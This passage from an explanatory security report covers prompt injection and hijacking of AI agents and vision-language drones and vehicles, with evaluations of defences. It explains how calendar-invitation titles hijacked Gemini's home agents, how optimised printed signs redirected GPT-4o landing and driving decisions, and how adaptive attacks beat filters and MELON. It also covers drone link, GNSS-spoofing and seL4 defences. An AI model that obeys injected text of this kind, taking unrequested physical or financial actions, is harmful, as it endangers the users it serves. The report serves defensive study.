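- An attacker who already knows a working text succeeds every second time, which is 100 times the average rate.

The contest results resemble the last case. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The published rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger from someone who has already found an attack, and better describes the search for one.

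### Rates for newer models

The 13 models in the contest date from 2025, and some developers have since reported better results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a report published with the model in June 2026, covers adaptive attacks on the model as a coding agent. According to a summary of the card by Digital Applied (2026), the attack success rate was 0.41 percent, compared with 2.09 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts in each scenario.

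That is a fivefold improvement, but it helps less against a persistent attacker. If these are per-attempt rates and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts falls from about 99 percent to about 56 percent. To bring that chance below 1 percent, the per-attempt rate would have to be about 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000.

Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the restricted model released alongside Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. It later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of the same kind. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also reports that resistance to prompt injection improved, but it lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. This weakness matters because many injected texts are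 written to look as if they come from someone in charge.

Developers run these tests on their own products and decide what to publish, so the figures are hard to compare. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no equivalent of Promptfoo's figures for longer attacks. Even honestly reported figures go out of date when someone finds a new kind of attack, as CAISI's 11 percent did.

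### From a calendar invitation to an open window

The contest used simulated tools, but Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked the versions of Google's Gemini assistants that customers used, on the researchers' own accounts and with the devices in an apartment. They put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and sent these to the target account. In early 2025, sending an invitation was often enough to get the text into someone's calendar, because one of Google's settings automatically added invitations from anyone. The researchers thought most people probably left that setting on.

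Google had built some protection into the assistant, which consisted of a coordinating model and several specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices. Only the coordinator could start another agent, and each agent's working material was private, so a hijacked calendar agent could not switch anything on. But the coordinator received the calendar agent's output, which included the title of the invitation.

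The attack had two stages. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent passed the attacker's event title to the coordinator, and nothing visible happened. The title contained an instruction for the coordinator to wait for an ordinary reply from the user. When the user thanked the assistant, the coordinator started the home agent, which opened the windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights.

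The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks in all. On Android phones they could also make the assistant start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, or open a web page that revealed the user's location. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and an ordinary computer, and could reach more people by sending more invitations.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73 percent of the threats they analysed as posing a high to critical risk. They scored each threat on the harm it could do and on how easy it was to carry out, including the equipment, skill and time needed, so the figure is not a success rate. Their videos show that the attacks worked on a commercial product, but not how often they would succeed against strangers, whose calendar settings and home devices vary.

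The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025 and published after Google had added several protections, including asking users more often to confirm sensitive actions. Google thanked them but called the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had opened real windows. With the new protections in place, the researchers lowered their rating of the remaining risk to between very low and medium.

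### Signs that give orders to drones and vehicles

A drone or vehicle whose model can read doesn't need an inbox to be vulnerable. The attacker can put instructions where its camera will see them. A model that accepts both words and pictures first converts each into the same kind of internal representation, and a language model then combines them:

y = L(V(I), T(p))

Here I is the camera picture, p is the owner's written instructions, V and T are the parts that convert the picture and the instructions, L is the language model, and y is its answer. Words on a sign enter through V, but L processes them together with the owner's instructions. Unlike the umbrella pattern that drew in camera drones, which relied on shapes that mean nothing to people, a sign relies on the model's ability to read.

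*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such signs on three simulated systems. One chose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, one drove a car, and one helped a drone track a particular vehicle. Each used either OpenAI's GPT-4o or InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download.

Simple signs often failed. When the researchers held up a plain sign telling the car to go ahead while pedestrians were crossing, the driving system correctly stopped. A second plain sign with different wording also failed, but when the researchers changed its colours and kept the wording, the system told the car to proceed.

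The researchers therefore automated the search for a good sign. A second AI model proposed short phrases, tried them on the target model and used the results to propose better ones. A program then tested combinations of phrase and colour, looking for the sign s that gave the attacker's answer on the largest number of pictures:

maximise the number of pictures i for which f(p, Iᵢ with sign s) = the attacker's answer

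The attacker must be able to query the model and know the instructions its owner gives it, but doesn't need its internal weights. Like the printed umbrella, a sign has to work from many views. Signs optimised for a single landing picture worked 84 percent of the time on the pictures used to design them, but only 48 percent of the time on new ones.

The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's answer on pictures that weren't used to design the signs. The last two rows show results from a real robotic vehicle, described below.

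| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a roof for landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drive a car | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Track a vehicle | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Real vehicle, sign beside the obstacle | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL chose the wrong roof 22 percent of the time even without a sign, so the sign accounts for only about 30 points of its 52 percent error rate with one. GPT-4o almost never made these mistakes without a sign, but it was much easier to mislead with one. Burbano and colleagues think this is because it reads text better.

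The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance. In the landing test with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain black and white worked 25.5 percent of the time, compared with 6.3 percent for well-chosen colours with poor wording. Signs with both good wording and good colours worked 73 percent of the time on the pictures used to design them. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also misled the driving system, so people nearby might not understand the signs.

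In a more realistic trial, the researchers let a simulated drone fly the whole landing. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the other roof, which was covered in debris, it landed there in 92 percent of runs, even though the lighting and the camera's height and angle kept changing.

The real vehicle was a small robot with a camera, facing another robot that blocked its path, so the right decision was to stop. With a printed sign on or next to the obstacle, GPT-4o usually ordered the vehicle forward. In one case its written explanation mentioned the danger of a collision and then gave the sign as the reason to go ahead. The rates count the model's decisions on photographs taken in different positions and lighting, so they do not measure how often a vehicle with other safety systems, such as automatic braking, would have crashed.

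Both models are old by late 2026 standards, and neither had any special training for driving or flying. The experiment shows that a printed sign can redirect a machine controlled this way, but today's models may resist it better. Banning machines from reading signs altogether isn't a good solution, because a car has to obey a road worker's handwritten sign.

### Safe actions that nobody ordered

A robot can be hijacked without doing anything that looks dangerous. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, give the example of a hospital robot told to take medicine to one nurses' station. A printed notice says that the station is closed and directs deliveries to another. The robot can travel there without hitting anything or speeding, so a system that checks only for physical danger would allow the trip, and the medicine would end up in the wrong place.

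One experiment tested injected changes of this kind on two models that plan robots' actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B. The models followed the injected change in 109 of 240 trials (45 percent), though the rate differed considerably between the two. The trials used written plans rather than moving robots, so they measure how often the planner follows an injected change, not how often a complete robot would carry it out.

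One injected notice may also affect several robots. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, studied a simulated kitchen in which a single model directed a team of robots. At each step, the model received all the robots' observations in one input and wrote an action for each robot. Text aimed at one robot was therefore also in the input the model used to direct the others, and the researchers found that the attack could spread to robots whose own observations had not been altered.

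Giving each robot a separate call to the model made harmful actions less frequent but did not stop them. The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and ran each attack only five times. The researchers added the attacker's text directly to the robots' observations instead of having a camera read it, so they expect harmful actions to be less frequent with real signs.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

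On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers, and North Korea rejected the accusation. Binance reported on 3 November that the attackers had used one of its own AI tools.

The attack took months, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026):

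1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a package that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team.
2. In September, a second employee went through what seemed to be a recruitment process, including a video meeting with the head of a company that did not exist. The "coding assignment" infected the employee's work computer.
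3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to take control of the devices of two wallet engineers. One of the devices had permission to deploy new software.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to deploy a malicious program, which carried out the theft.

Whether AI played an important part depends on whether people mean the attackers' AI or the victim's. The day after the theft, before Binance's report, a security specialist at the company Immunefi said there was no sign of AI in the attack, according to The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026). That comment was about AI used by the attackers. Binance's report does not contradict it, because the AI tool it describes belonged to the victim.

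Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, considers Binance's internal AI tool the new element in the theft. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, he pointed out that the other elements required no language model. These were a tampered package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions. Binance did not single out the tool, but listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among several techniques, including fake interviews and malicious downloads, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

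The AI tool helped the attackers get from an employee's computer, which they already controlled, to the two computers that mattered. It did not carry out the theft. Without it they would have needed another route, and they might well have found one, since they had already deceived two employees. But another route could have taken longer and given Binance another chance to notice them, as it had in June.

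The news accounts don't explain how the attackers made the tool work for them. They may have planted instructions in something it read, or they may have used it from the infected computer with that employee's permissions. The second method would be hijacking without prompt injection, because the tool would have been following commands that appeared to come from its authorised user. Making the tool more resistant to injected text would not have prevented that, but tighter limits on what it could do on other people's computers might have.

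Binance also said it had detected and stopped 57 other attacks in 2026 that it suspected were linked to North Korea. One of the 58 known attempts succeeded, a rate of less than 2 percent.

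## Trials of defences for devices and radio links

Each defence for a drone, car or phone blocks a particular kind of attack, so an opponent who cannot jam a drone may try to deceive it, break into its software or shoot it down.

### Command links that check the sender

SkyJack could take over a Parrot drone because the drone obeyed anyone who joined its Wi-Fi. Authentication removes that weakness. The pilot's control station and the drone share a secret key k, and the station sends each message m with a short code calculated from both:

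t = MAC(k, m)

The drone repeats the calculation and obeys only if the codes match. An attacker without the key k cannot produce the right code for a new command. If it works, this check should also stop the false reconnect commands that a Ukrainian unit used against Russian drones.

The two main open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, both use a message format called MAVLink. Its first version has no authentication, according to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), so anyone who can transmit on the right frequency can insert commands. The second version has optional signing. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, this adds 13 bytes to every message and makes the drone reject unsigned messages, except for some safety-critical ones. Signing does not encrypt messages, and PX4 ships with it switched off.

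At 50 messages a second, 13-byte signatures take up 5,200 bits a second. That is 27 percent of the capacity of the slowest radios in common use, which carry 19,200 bits a second, but only 2 percent of a link that carries 250,000 bits a second. Encryption also takes processing power and can delay the drone's responses, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* adds that it can cause compatibility problems in systems designed for minimal overhead.

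Managing the keys is probably the greater burden. According to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, operators must replace keys by hand. If every control station loses the key, someone has to remove the drone's memory card or reload its firmware through a physical connection. Every device on a MAVLink network shares one key, so an enemy who captures a drone and extracts its key may be able to command the others.

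The protections on a radio link fail if the computer holding its keys is insecure. Testers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, broke into a quadcopter through a flaw in its video camera software and overwrote the keys that protected its link. They then flew it back to their base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Authentication and encryption also do not stop an attacker from jamming the link.

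### Satellite signals with proof of origin

Civilian satellite navigation now has an authentication service, on Europe's Galileo system. It is called OSNMA and became operational in July 2025. A satellite cannot share a secret key with billions of receivers, because any owner could extract the key and forge signals with it. OSNMA solves this by publishing each key late:

1. The satellite broadcasts its navigation data.
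2. It then broadcasts a code calculated from the data and a key that nobody outside the system has seen.
3. About 30 seconds later it publishes the key, and the receiver checks the code.

The keys form a chain, Kᵢ = H(Kᵢ₊₁), where H is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so nobody can predict the next key from those already published. A receiver checks a newly published key by applying H repeatedly until it reaches a first key that carries Galileo's digital signature.

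ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports live trials at Jammertest, an annual outdoor exercise in Norway, in which receivers used OSNMA, Galileo's message authentication service, to distinguish genuine navigation messages from maliciously altered ones. The service is free, and many receivers need only new software to use it. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph (the device that records driving time) with OSNMA. In these vehicles, the likely spoofer is a driver who wants to hide working hours.

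According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), the service lets a receiver identify data that fail an authentication check, but it does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. It authenticates the data, which include the satellites' positions, but not the signal timing that the Texas team shifted to capture its helicopter. A planned second service would also authenticate the ranging signal.

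Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, found another gap. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to forge old messages, so a receiver must reject messages that are out of date. It does this by comparing the time in the signal with its own clock:

|t_clock − t_signal| < B

Here B is the largest error the receiver tolerates. If an attacker can also change the receiver's clock, both times can be wrong by the same amount and still agree. The researchers tested two commercial and two open-source receivers, and all their attacks passed the check and moved the receivers to a chosen place and time. The attacks worked because the clock relied on an unprotected source, not because the cryptography failed, so makers can fix the weakness by securing the clock.

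The US military has a stronger signal, M-code, which encrypts the ranging code. A spoofer without the keys cannot generate a matching copy, though a powerful enough jammer can still drown out the signal. Work on M-code began in 1999, the first satellite able to broadcast it went up in 2005, and the Pentagon hoped to start using it in 2009. Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code's tunnel* (2026) reported in July that the Army had fielded nearly 4,000 receivers. GAO estimates that US forces may need up to a million.

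The Army has finished testing the M-code cards for ground vehicles, but tests for ships and aircraft will run into fiscal 2027. The aircraft card did not meet its accuracy requirement on the Gray Eagle drone, and officials relaxed the requirement after the Army decided it did not need the extra accuracy. Gray Eagle is the only uncrewed Army aircraft that will get M-code, because the receivers are too big and heavy and use too much power for small drones.

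### Navigating without satellites

An inertial system calculates position from the aircraft's own acceleration and rotation, so jamming and spoofing have nothing to act on. The cost is drift. A constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error of about

e = ½·b·t²

If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better sensors slow the drift but cost more, so designers usually use another source to correct the position periodically.

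A camera can provide that correction. Before the flight, the operators load pictures of the ground along the route. In flight, the software compares the camera's view with the stored pictures and looks for the place that fits best. One common method scores each possible place u by the correlation between the camera picture I and the stored picture Mᵤ:

best position = the u with the highest corr(I, Mᵤ)

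Overall brightness doesn't affect correlation, so a uniformly darker picture does no harm. Shadows that fall in a different direction, or snow over half the fields, change the pattern and lower the correct location's score.

Ukrainian military intelligence documented such a system, called Susanin, on a recent version of the Geran-4, a Russian long-range attack drone, according to The Kyiv Independent. UNN's *How the Russians made their "Gerans" even more dangerous* describes the same module on a variant of the faster Geran-5. It reports that the module is less accurate than satellite navigation and serves as a backup, and that its accuracy depends on lighting, season and shadows and drops noticeably at night. 24 Kanal's *"Герань-5" научилась летать без GPS* is more cautious about calling it the same module, since nobody has confirmed that the Geran-5's system is Susanin.

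American Tomahawk cruise missiles used this idea decades ago, and Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, told UA.News that Russia had already used it on its Lancet, Molniya and V2U drones. The Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point also uses it, comparing camera images with a map to make the final correction to its inertial systems, its chief executive, Iryna Terekh, said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*.

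Wreckage shows that the equipment is on board, but not how often it guides a drone to its target. Russia has kept enlarging the satellite antenna arrays on its Gerans, so it apparently still relies mainly on satellites. Image matching also needs distinctive ground below, and open sea has little to match. A drone approaching a port across the Gulf of Finland would therefore have to go back to inertial navigation for that part of the route.

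### Behaviour when the link fails

When a drone loses contact with its pilot, the best response depends on the situation. Landing is sensible for a delivery drone over an empty field but lets the enemy capture a military drone. Turning back saves the drone if the fault was accidental, but Ukrainian jammers exploit this response to keep Russian drones circling. A drone that navigates home by spoofed GPS will also fly to the wrong place. Using an inertial estimate or a stored map makes the return safer, and varying the response from flight to flight makes it harder to exploit.

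Some Gerans use last-mile autonomy to continue the attack, steering by camera towards a target that the pilot selected before jamming cut the link.

### Replacing the radio with a cable

Fibre-optic control replaces the radio link with a glass fibre about as thin as a hair, which unwinds from a spool on the drone and carries commands one way and video the other. There is no radio signal to jam, imitate or overhear, and detectors that pick up radio transmissions miss the drone. The pilot can also fly into buildings and behind hills that would block a radio signal.

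Russia first used fibre-optic drones on a large scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* reports that they contributed to Ukraine losing 25 percent more vehicles there than Russia did. This comparison doesn't show how much the cable mattered, because Ukraine's troops in Kursk depended on a single supply road, which any kind of drone attack would have made dangerous.

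Ukraine then adopted fibre-optic drones quickly. They rose from about a fifth to 70 percent of the drones its National Guard uses (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). The defence ministry received 374,000 of them in 2025, and by April 2026 it had received more than 92 percent of that number again (*Defense Ministry updates procurement mechanism for fiber-optic drones*, 2026).

Other accounts describe a less complete change. In May 2026 the Ukrainian soldier Dimko Zhluktenko wrote that units were using fibre less than before because of its price. That month an Azov brigade officer said in 24 Kanal's *Не на оптоволокні* that Russian troops in his sector still flew radio-controlled drones more often than fibre ones, mainly for their longer range. These statements can all be true because they concern different forces and months. The National Guard's figure measures which drones its units fly, not how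 many reach their targets.

The spool is the main disadvantage of fibre-optic drones. Its weight and bulk require a larger frame, stronger motors and a bigger battery, so the drone is slower, less agile and easier to shoot down, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025). The fibre can snag or break. It also glitters in sunlight and can lead the enemy back to the launch site, so crews have to move more often.

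The range of fibre-optic drones has grown. One Ukrainian commander said in spring 2025 that most of his regiment's spools held 10 kilometres. By 2026 the longest known to be in use held about 50 kilometres, according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026). Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026) reports that a Chinese company now sells spools of up to 100 kilometres in Russia. Longer spools are heavier, however, so a drone may not be able to carry the full length and a useful warhead.

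Ukraine makes no optical fibre, and its drones destroyed Russia's only factory in 2025, so both sides depend mostly on China. They also compete with data centres for fibre. Zhluktenko put the price of a 50-kilometre spool at $2,500, up from $300. Defenders have also put up nets over roads and rotating barbed-wire fences meant to catch and cut the fibre trailing behind drones.

### HACMS and the helicopter

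A cable protects the link but not the software at either end. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS, used formal verification to protect the software, first on the quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by researchers who worked on the programme, reports that in 2013 a hired red team broke into the original helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

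Like many vehicles, the helicopter had one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for the camera, navigation and the link to the ground. The mission computer's software was a single large program, so an intruder in any part of it could reach the rest. The HACMS engineers rebuilt it on seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code that mainly keeps programs apart and controls which of them may communicate.

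The central proof about seL4 compares the code with a precise specification of what the kernel should do:

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

If no allowed behaviour lets one program write to another's memory without permission, the code cannot allow this either. The researchers proved four main properties and checked the proofs by machine.

| Property | What it guarantees | What it means on the drone |
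|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The kernel does only what its specification allows | A malformed request cannot make the kernel run an attacker's code |
| Authority confinement | No program ever gains more access than the design gives it | Camera software cannot acquire access to the motors |
| Integrity | No program can change data without permission | Camera software cannot overwrite the link's keys |
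| Confidentiality | No program can read data without permission, except through clues in timing | Camera software cannot read the keys |

Integrity is the property that would have stopped the quadcopter's hijackers, who got in through the camera and replaced the keys.

Boeing's own engineers did most of the conversion, in three steps:

1. They ran the old software unchanged inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This added no security but made the next steps possible.
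2. They split the software into separate compartments with a few narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the ground link, the cryptography and the mission manager as small programs in a language that rules out many common memory errors. The camera and Wi-Fi stayed on ordinary Linux, in a compartment the engineers assumed an attacker would enter.

After that, a command could reach the flight computer only through the part that checked its authenticity.

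The red team then had six weeks to break in. DARPA's *HACMS* says that the team's first attempts failed, after which the organisers gave it control of the camera compartment. The team also had all the code and documentation, and access to the helicopter's external communications. It still could not get out of the compartment or disrupt anything beyond it.

In February 2017 they repeated the attack in flight, near a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona. They attacked the mission computer with malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course. The researchers write that the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA says there were two test pilots aboard and that they noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

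This is unusually good evidence for a defence, because testers with nearly every advantage failed against a machine of the same type that they had previously controlled. One team's six weeks could not rule out an undiscovered route, though, and the account comes from the people who ran the programme. The stronger assurance comes from the proof, and only as far as its assumptions hold:

- The processor behaves as the mathematical model of it does, and the engineers have configured the system correctly.
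- The cryptography is strong and free of errors, and nobody has stolen the keys.
- Nobody jams or floods the radio link, since the design does not try to prevent that.
- The programs above the kernel do their own jobs properly. The networking code was ordinary C, and the argument that the whole aircraft was secure remained partly informal.

Isolation also could not stop an intruder in the camera compartment from sending false pictures to the mission manager, which checked the pictures but could not verify that they showed what was really outside. The quadcopter and helicopter would still have obeyed a harmful order from an authorised station. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but cause a failure.

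To convert the quadcopter, engineers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified software for a team of surveillance drones inside a compartment on seL4, using real hardware in a simulated mission. The test showed that existing software can run this way, but it did not include an attack.

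Cars can use the same principle without a verified kernel. A gateway between the entertainment unit and the driving computers can be set to pass only a short list of harmless messages. The Jeep's internal network did not enforce such a limit. Each feature that has to work across the gateway, such as parking from a phone app, adds a message to the list that an attacker could misuse.

### Updates the device can check

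Signed updates stop an intruder from loading altered code onto a device. The maker signs a short fingerprint of the update with a private key that never leaves the company, and the device installs the update only if the signature is valid. The Jeep's entertainment unit lacked this check on its second chip.

A signature shows who approved the code, but if an intruder changes the code before approval, the altered version gets a valid signature too. In 2020, intruders planted a backdoor in network-management software made by the American company SolarWinds, which then signed and distributed the update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. Old versions with known flaws also carry valid signatures, so devices need a version counter that cannot go backwards.

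Signing also limits what owners can do with their own devices. Russian troops run "1001" on consumer drones without the maker's approval, and a signature check they could not bypass would have stopped them.

### Hardening a phone

Zero-click attacks need a program that processes a stranger's data automatically. Lockdown Mode, which Apple introduced in 2022, reduces the number of such programs. It blocks most types of message attachment, turns off link previews and some complex web features, and rejects FaceTime calls from people the owner has not contacted. Operation Triangulation began with an attachment, a type of input that Lockdown Mode restricts.

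Citizen Lab provided the best early field evidence on Lockdown Mode. In 2023 it reported that the mode had warned some targets of Pegasus attacks as they happened, and later that year it and Apple concluded that the mode blocks another Pegasus zero-click attack. These were real attacks by a capable company, so they are better evidence than a laboratory test. But few people switch the mode on, and a phone it failed to protect might show no signs of the attack, so these cases do not show how often the mode fails.

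Apple has also added protection that is on by default. The iPhone 17, released in September 2025, labels each small block of memory with one of 16 tags, and a program must present the matching tag to use the block. An exploit that has to guess a tag has a 1 in 16 chance of being right, and a wrong guess crashes the program and leaves a trace. If an exploit needs two independent guesses, the chance falls to 1 in 256.

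None of these defences helps when police install spyware on a detained student's phone or when a soldier scans a disguised Signal QR code. Lockdown Mode also makes a phone less convenient, and memory tagging is available only to people who can buy a recent model.

### Why cheap and old devices go without

An attack drone may fly once, so its makers judge any extra part by the cost of each successful strike. If a drone costs C and succeeds with probability p, a strike costs C/p on average. Adding a defence that costs c and raises the probability to p′ pays off only if

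p′/p > (C + c)/C

If a $500 radio drone succeeds 20 percent of the time, adding a $300 fibre spool pays off only if it raises the success rate above 32 percent. A $2,500 spool could not pay off, because the rate would have to exceed 120 percent. If heavy jamming has cut the radio drone's success rate to 2 percent, however, the $2,500 spool pays off above 12 percent. Whether fibre is worth buying can therefore vary between sectors. The formula leaves out the crew's time and danger, and including them would favour the drone that succeeds more often.

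Another reason is that PX4 leaves the security of the links to whoever builds the finished drone, and a small manufacturer in a hurry may keep the default settings. Buyers compare range, camera and price, and cannot easily see whether a drone checks its commands.

Old equipment is even harder to protect. A radio with no spare processing power may not be able to run modern cryptography, and upgrading one end of a link cuts off every device that still uses the old format. Even the US military took years to encrypt the video from its Predator drones. Owners have little reason to look for an update while their camera still shows a clear picture. Some never install even a free fix, which is probably why attackers still try to exploit old flaws in street cameras.

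## Trials of defences for AI models and agents

Prompt injection leaves no faulty code to patch. Developers can instead train or filter the model so that manipulation rarely works, and limit what the model can do when manipulation succeeds.

### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it is still learning and correcting its mistakes. For image recognition, the developer looks for the weights θ that

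minimise the average of [max L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The part in brackets is the attacker's search for an adversarial example. The developer then adjusts the weights so that even this example does little harm, and repeats both steps because each change to the weights requires a new search.

Changing each pixel by 0.06 fooled the four-pixel tank detector described earlier. Suppose adversarial training moves its weights from 2, −1, 1 and −2 to 1.5, −1, 0.5 and −0.5. The same picture now scores 0.50, and the attacker can lower that by only 0.06 × 3.5 = 0.21, so the detector still reports a tank. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.15 would succeed, because the training covered only smaller changes.

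Text has no equivalent of ε, since an attacker can write anything. Developers often run an automated attack program against an agent, then retrain the agent on every injection that worked.

Training a model on a larger collection of attacks does not always protect it better. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two attack programs against Qwen3-4B, a small model. One program found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. A gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

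The researchers think the attack programs found a trick that worked and then reworded it thousands of times. Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack program for finding new kinds of trick and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks worked less than 0.5 percent of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were known weak spots.

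### Filters that read the input first

An input filter is a separate model that reads outside text before the agent does and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Developers can add one without changing the agent, but a strict filter also blocks harmless text.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a set of tests that generates new attacks, shows how much a filter can reduce an agent's useful work. Without a filter, an agent using DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a large Chinese model, completed 89.5 percent of its ordinary tasks, and fixed attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. A filter called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but cut the share of completed tasks to 54.4 percent, a loss of nearly two-fifths. It gave little protection against an attacker who adapts, since adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time.

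### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

The largest test of this problem, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), covered 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers attacked each defence with methods tuned to its design. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attacks, scored them and used the best to propose better ones.

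| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
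| Protect AI Detector | Filter | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text makes a model fail a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded in as few as 1 percent of attempts against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

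MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarise the outside text. If the agent tries to take the same actions as before, the text must be causing them, so MELON raises an alarm. Attackers who knew the design used that knowledge to beat it by writing instructions that did not apply when the agent was summarising.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. The automated search succeeded in 69 percent of a selected group of scenarios, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

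These figures show what a determined attacker with plenty of computing power can achieve, not how often an ordinary attacker succeeds. The program attacking the filters received each filter's confidence score after every try. A stranger sending an email would not see those scores, but an attacker can often practise on a private copy of a published filter. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth using against unskilled attackers. The tests differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71 percent does not prove it is the best of the four filters.

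### Lower success rates on newer models

Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training has worked for images only when developers kept searching for new attacks during training. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI now does something similar with text, training a model called GPT-Red to attack other models while they learn to resist it. In a copy of the public contest on hijacking agents, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios against GPT-5.1. It also hijacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting prices and cancelling another customer's order.

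OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train its models since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, partly because it was trained on attacks from the same system. One technique that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time worked on Sol less than 10 percent of the time.

Anthropic's models have improved too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of tries on Gray Swan's benchmark.

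| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The attack success rate after 15 tries was 9.2 percent for the best model from another developer and between 24 and 53 percent for most of the others. Attackers had a 33.6 percent chance of beating Claude Opus 4.5 within ten tries on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

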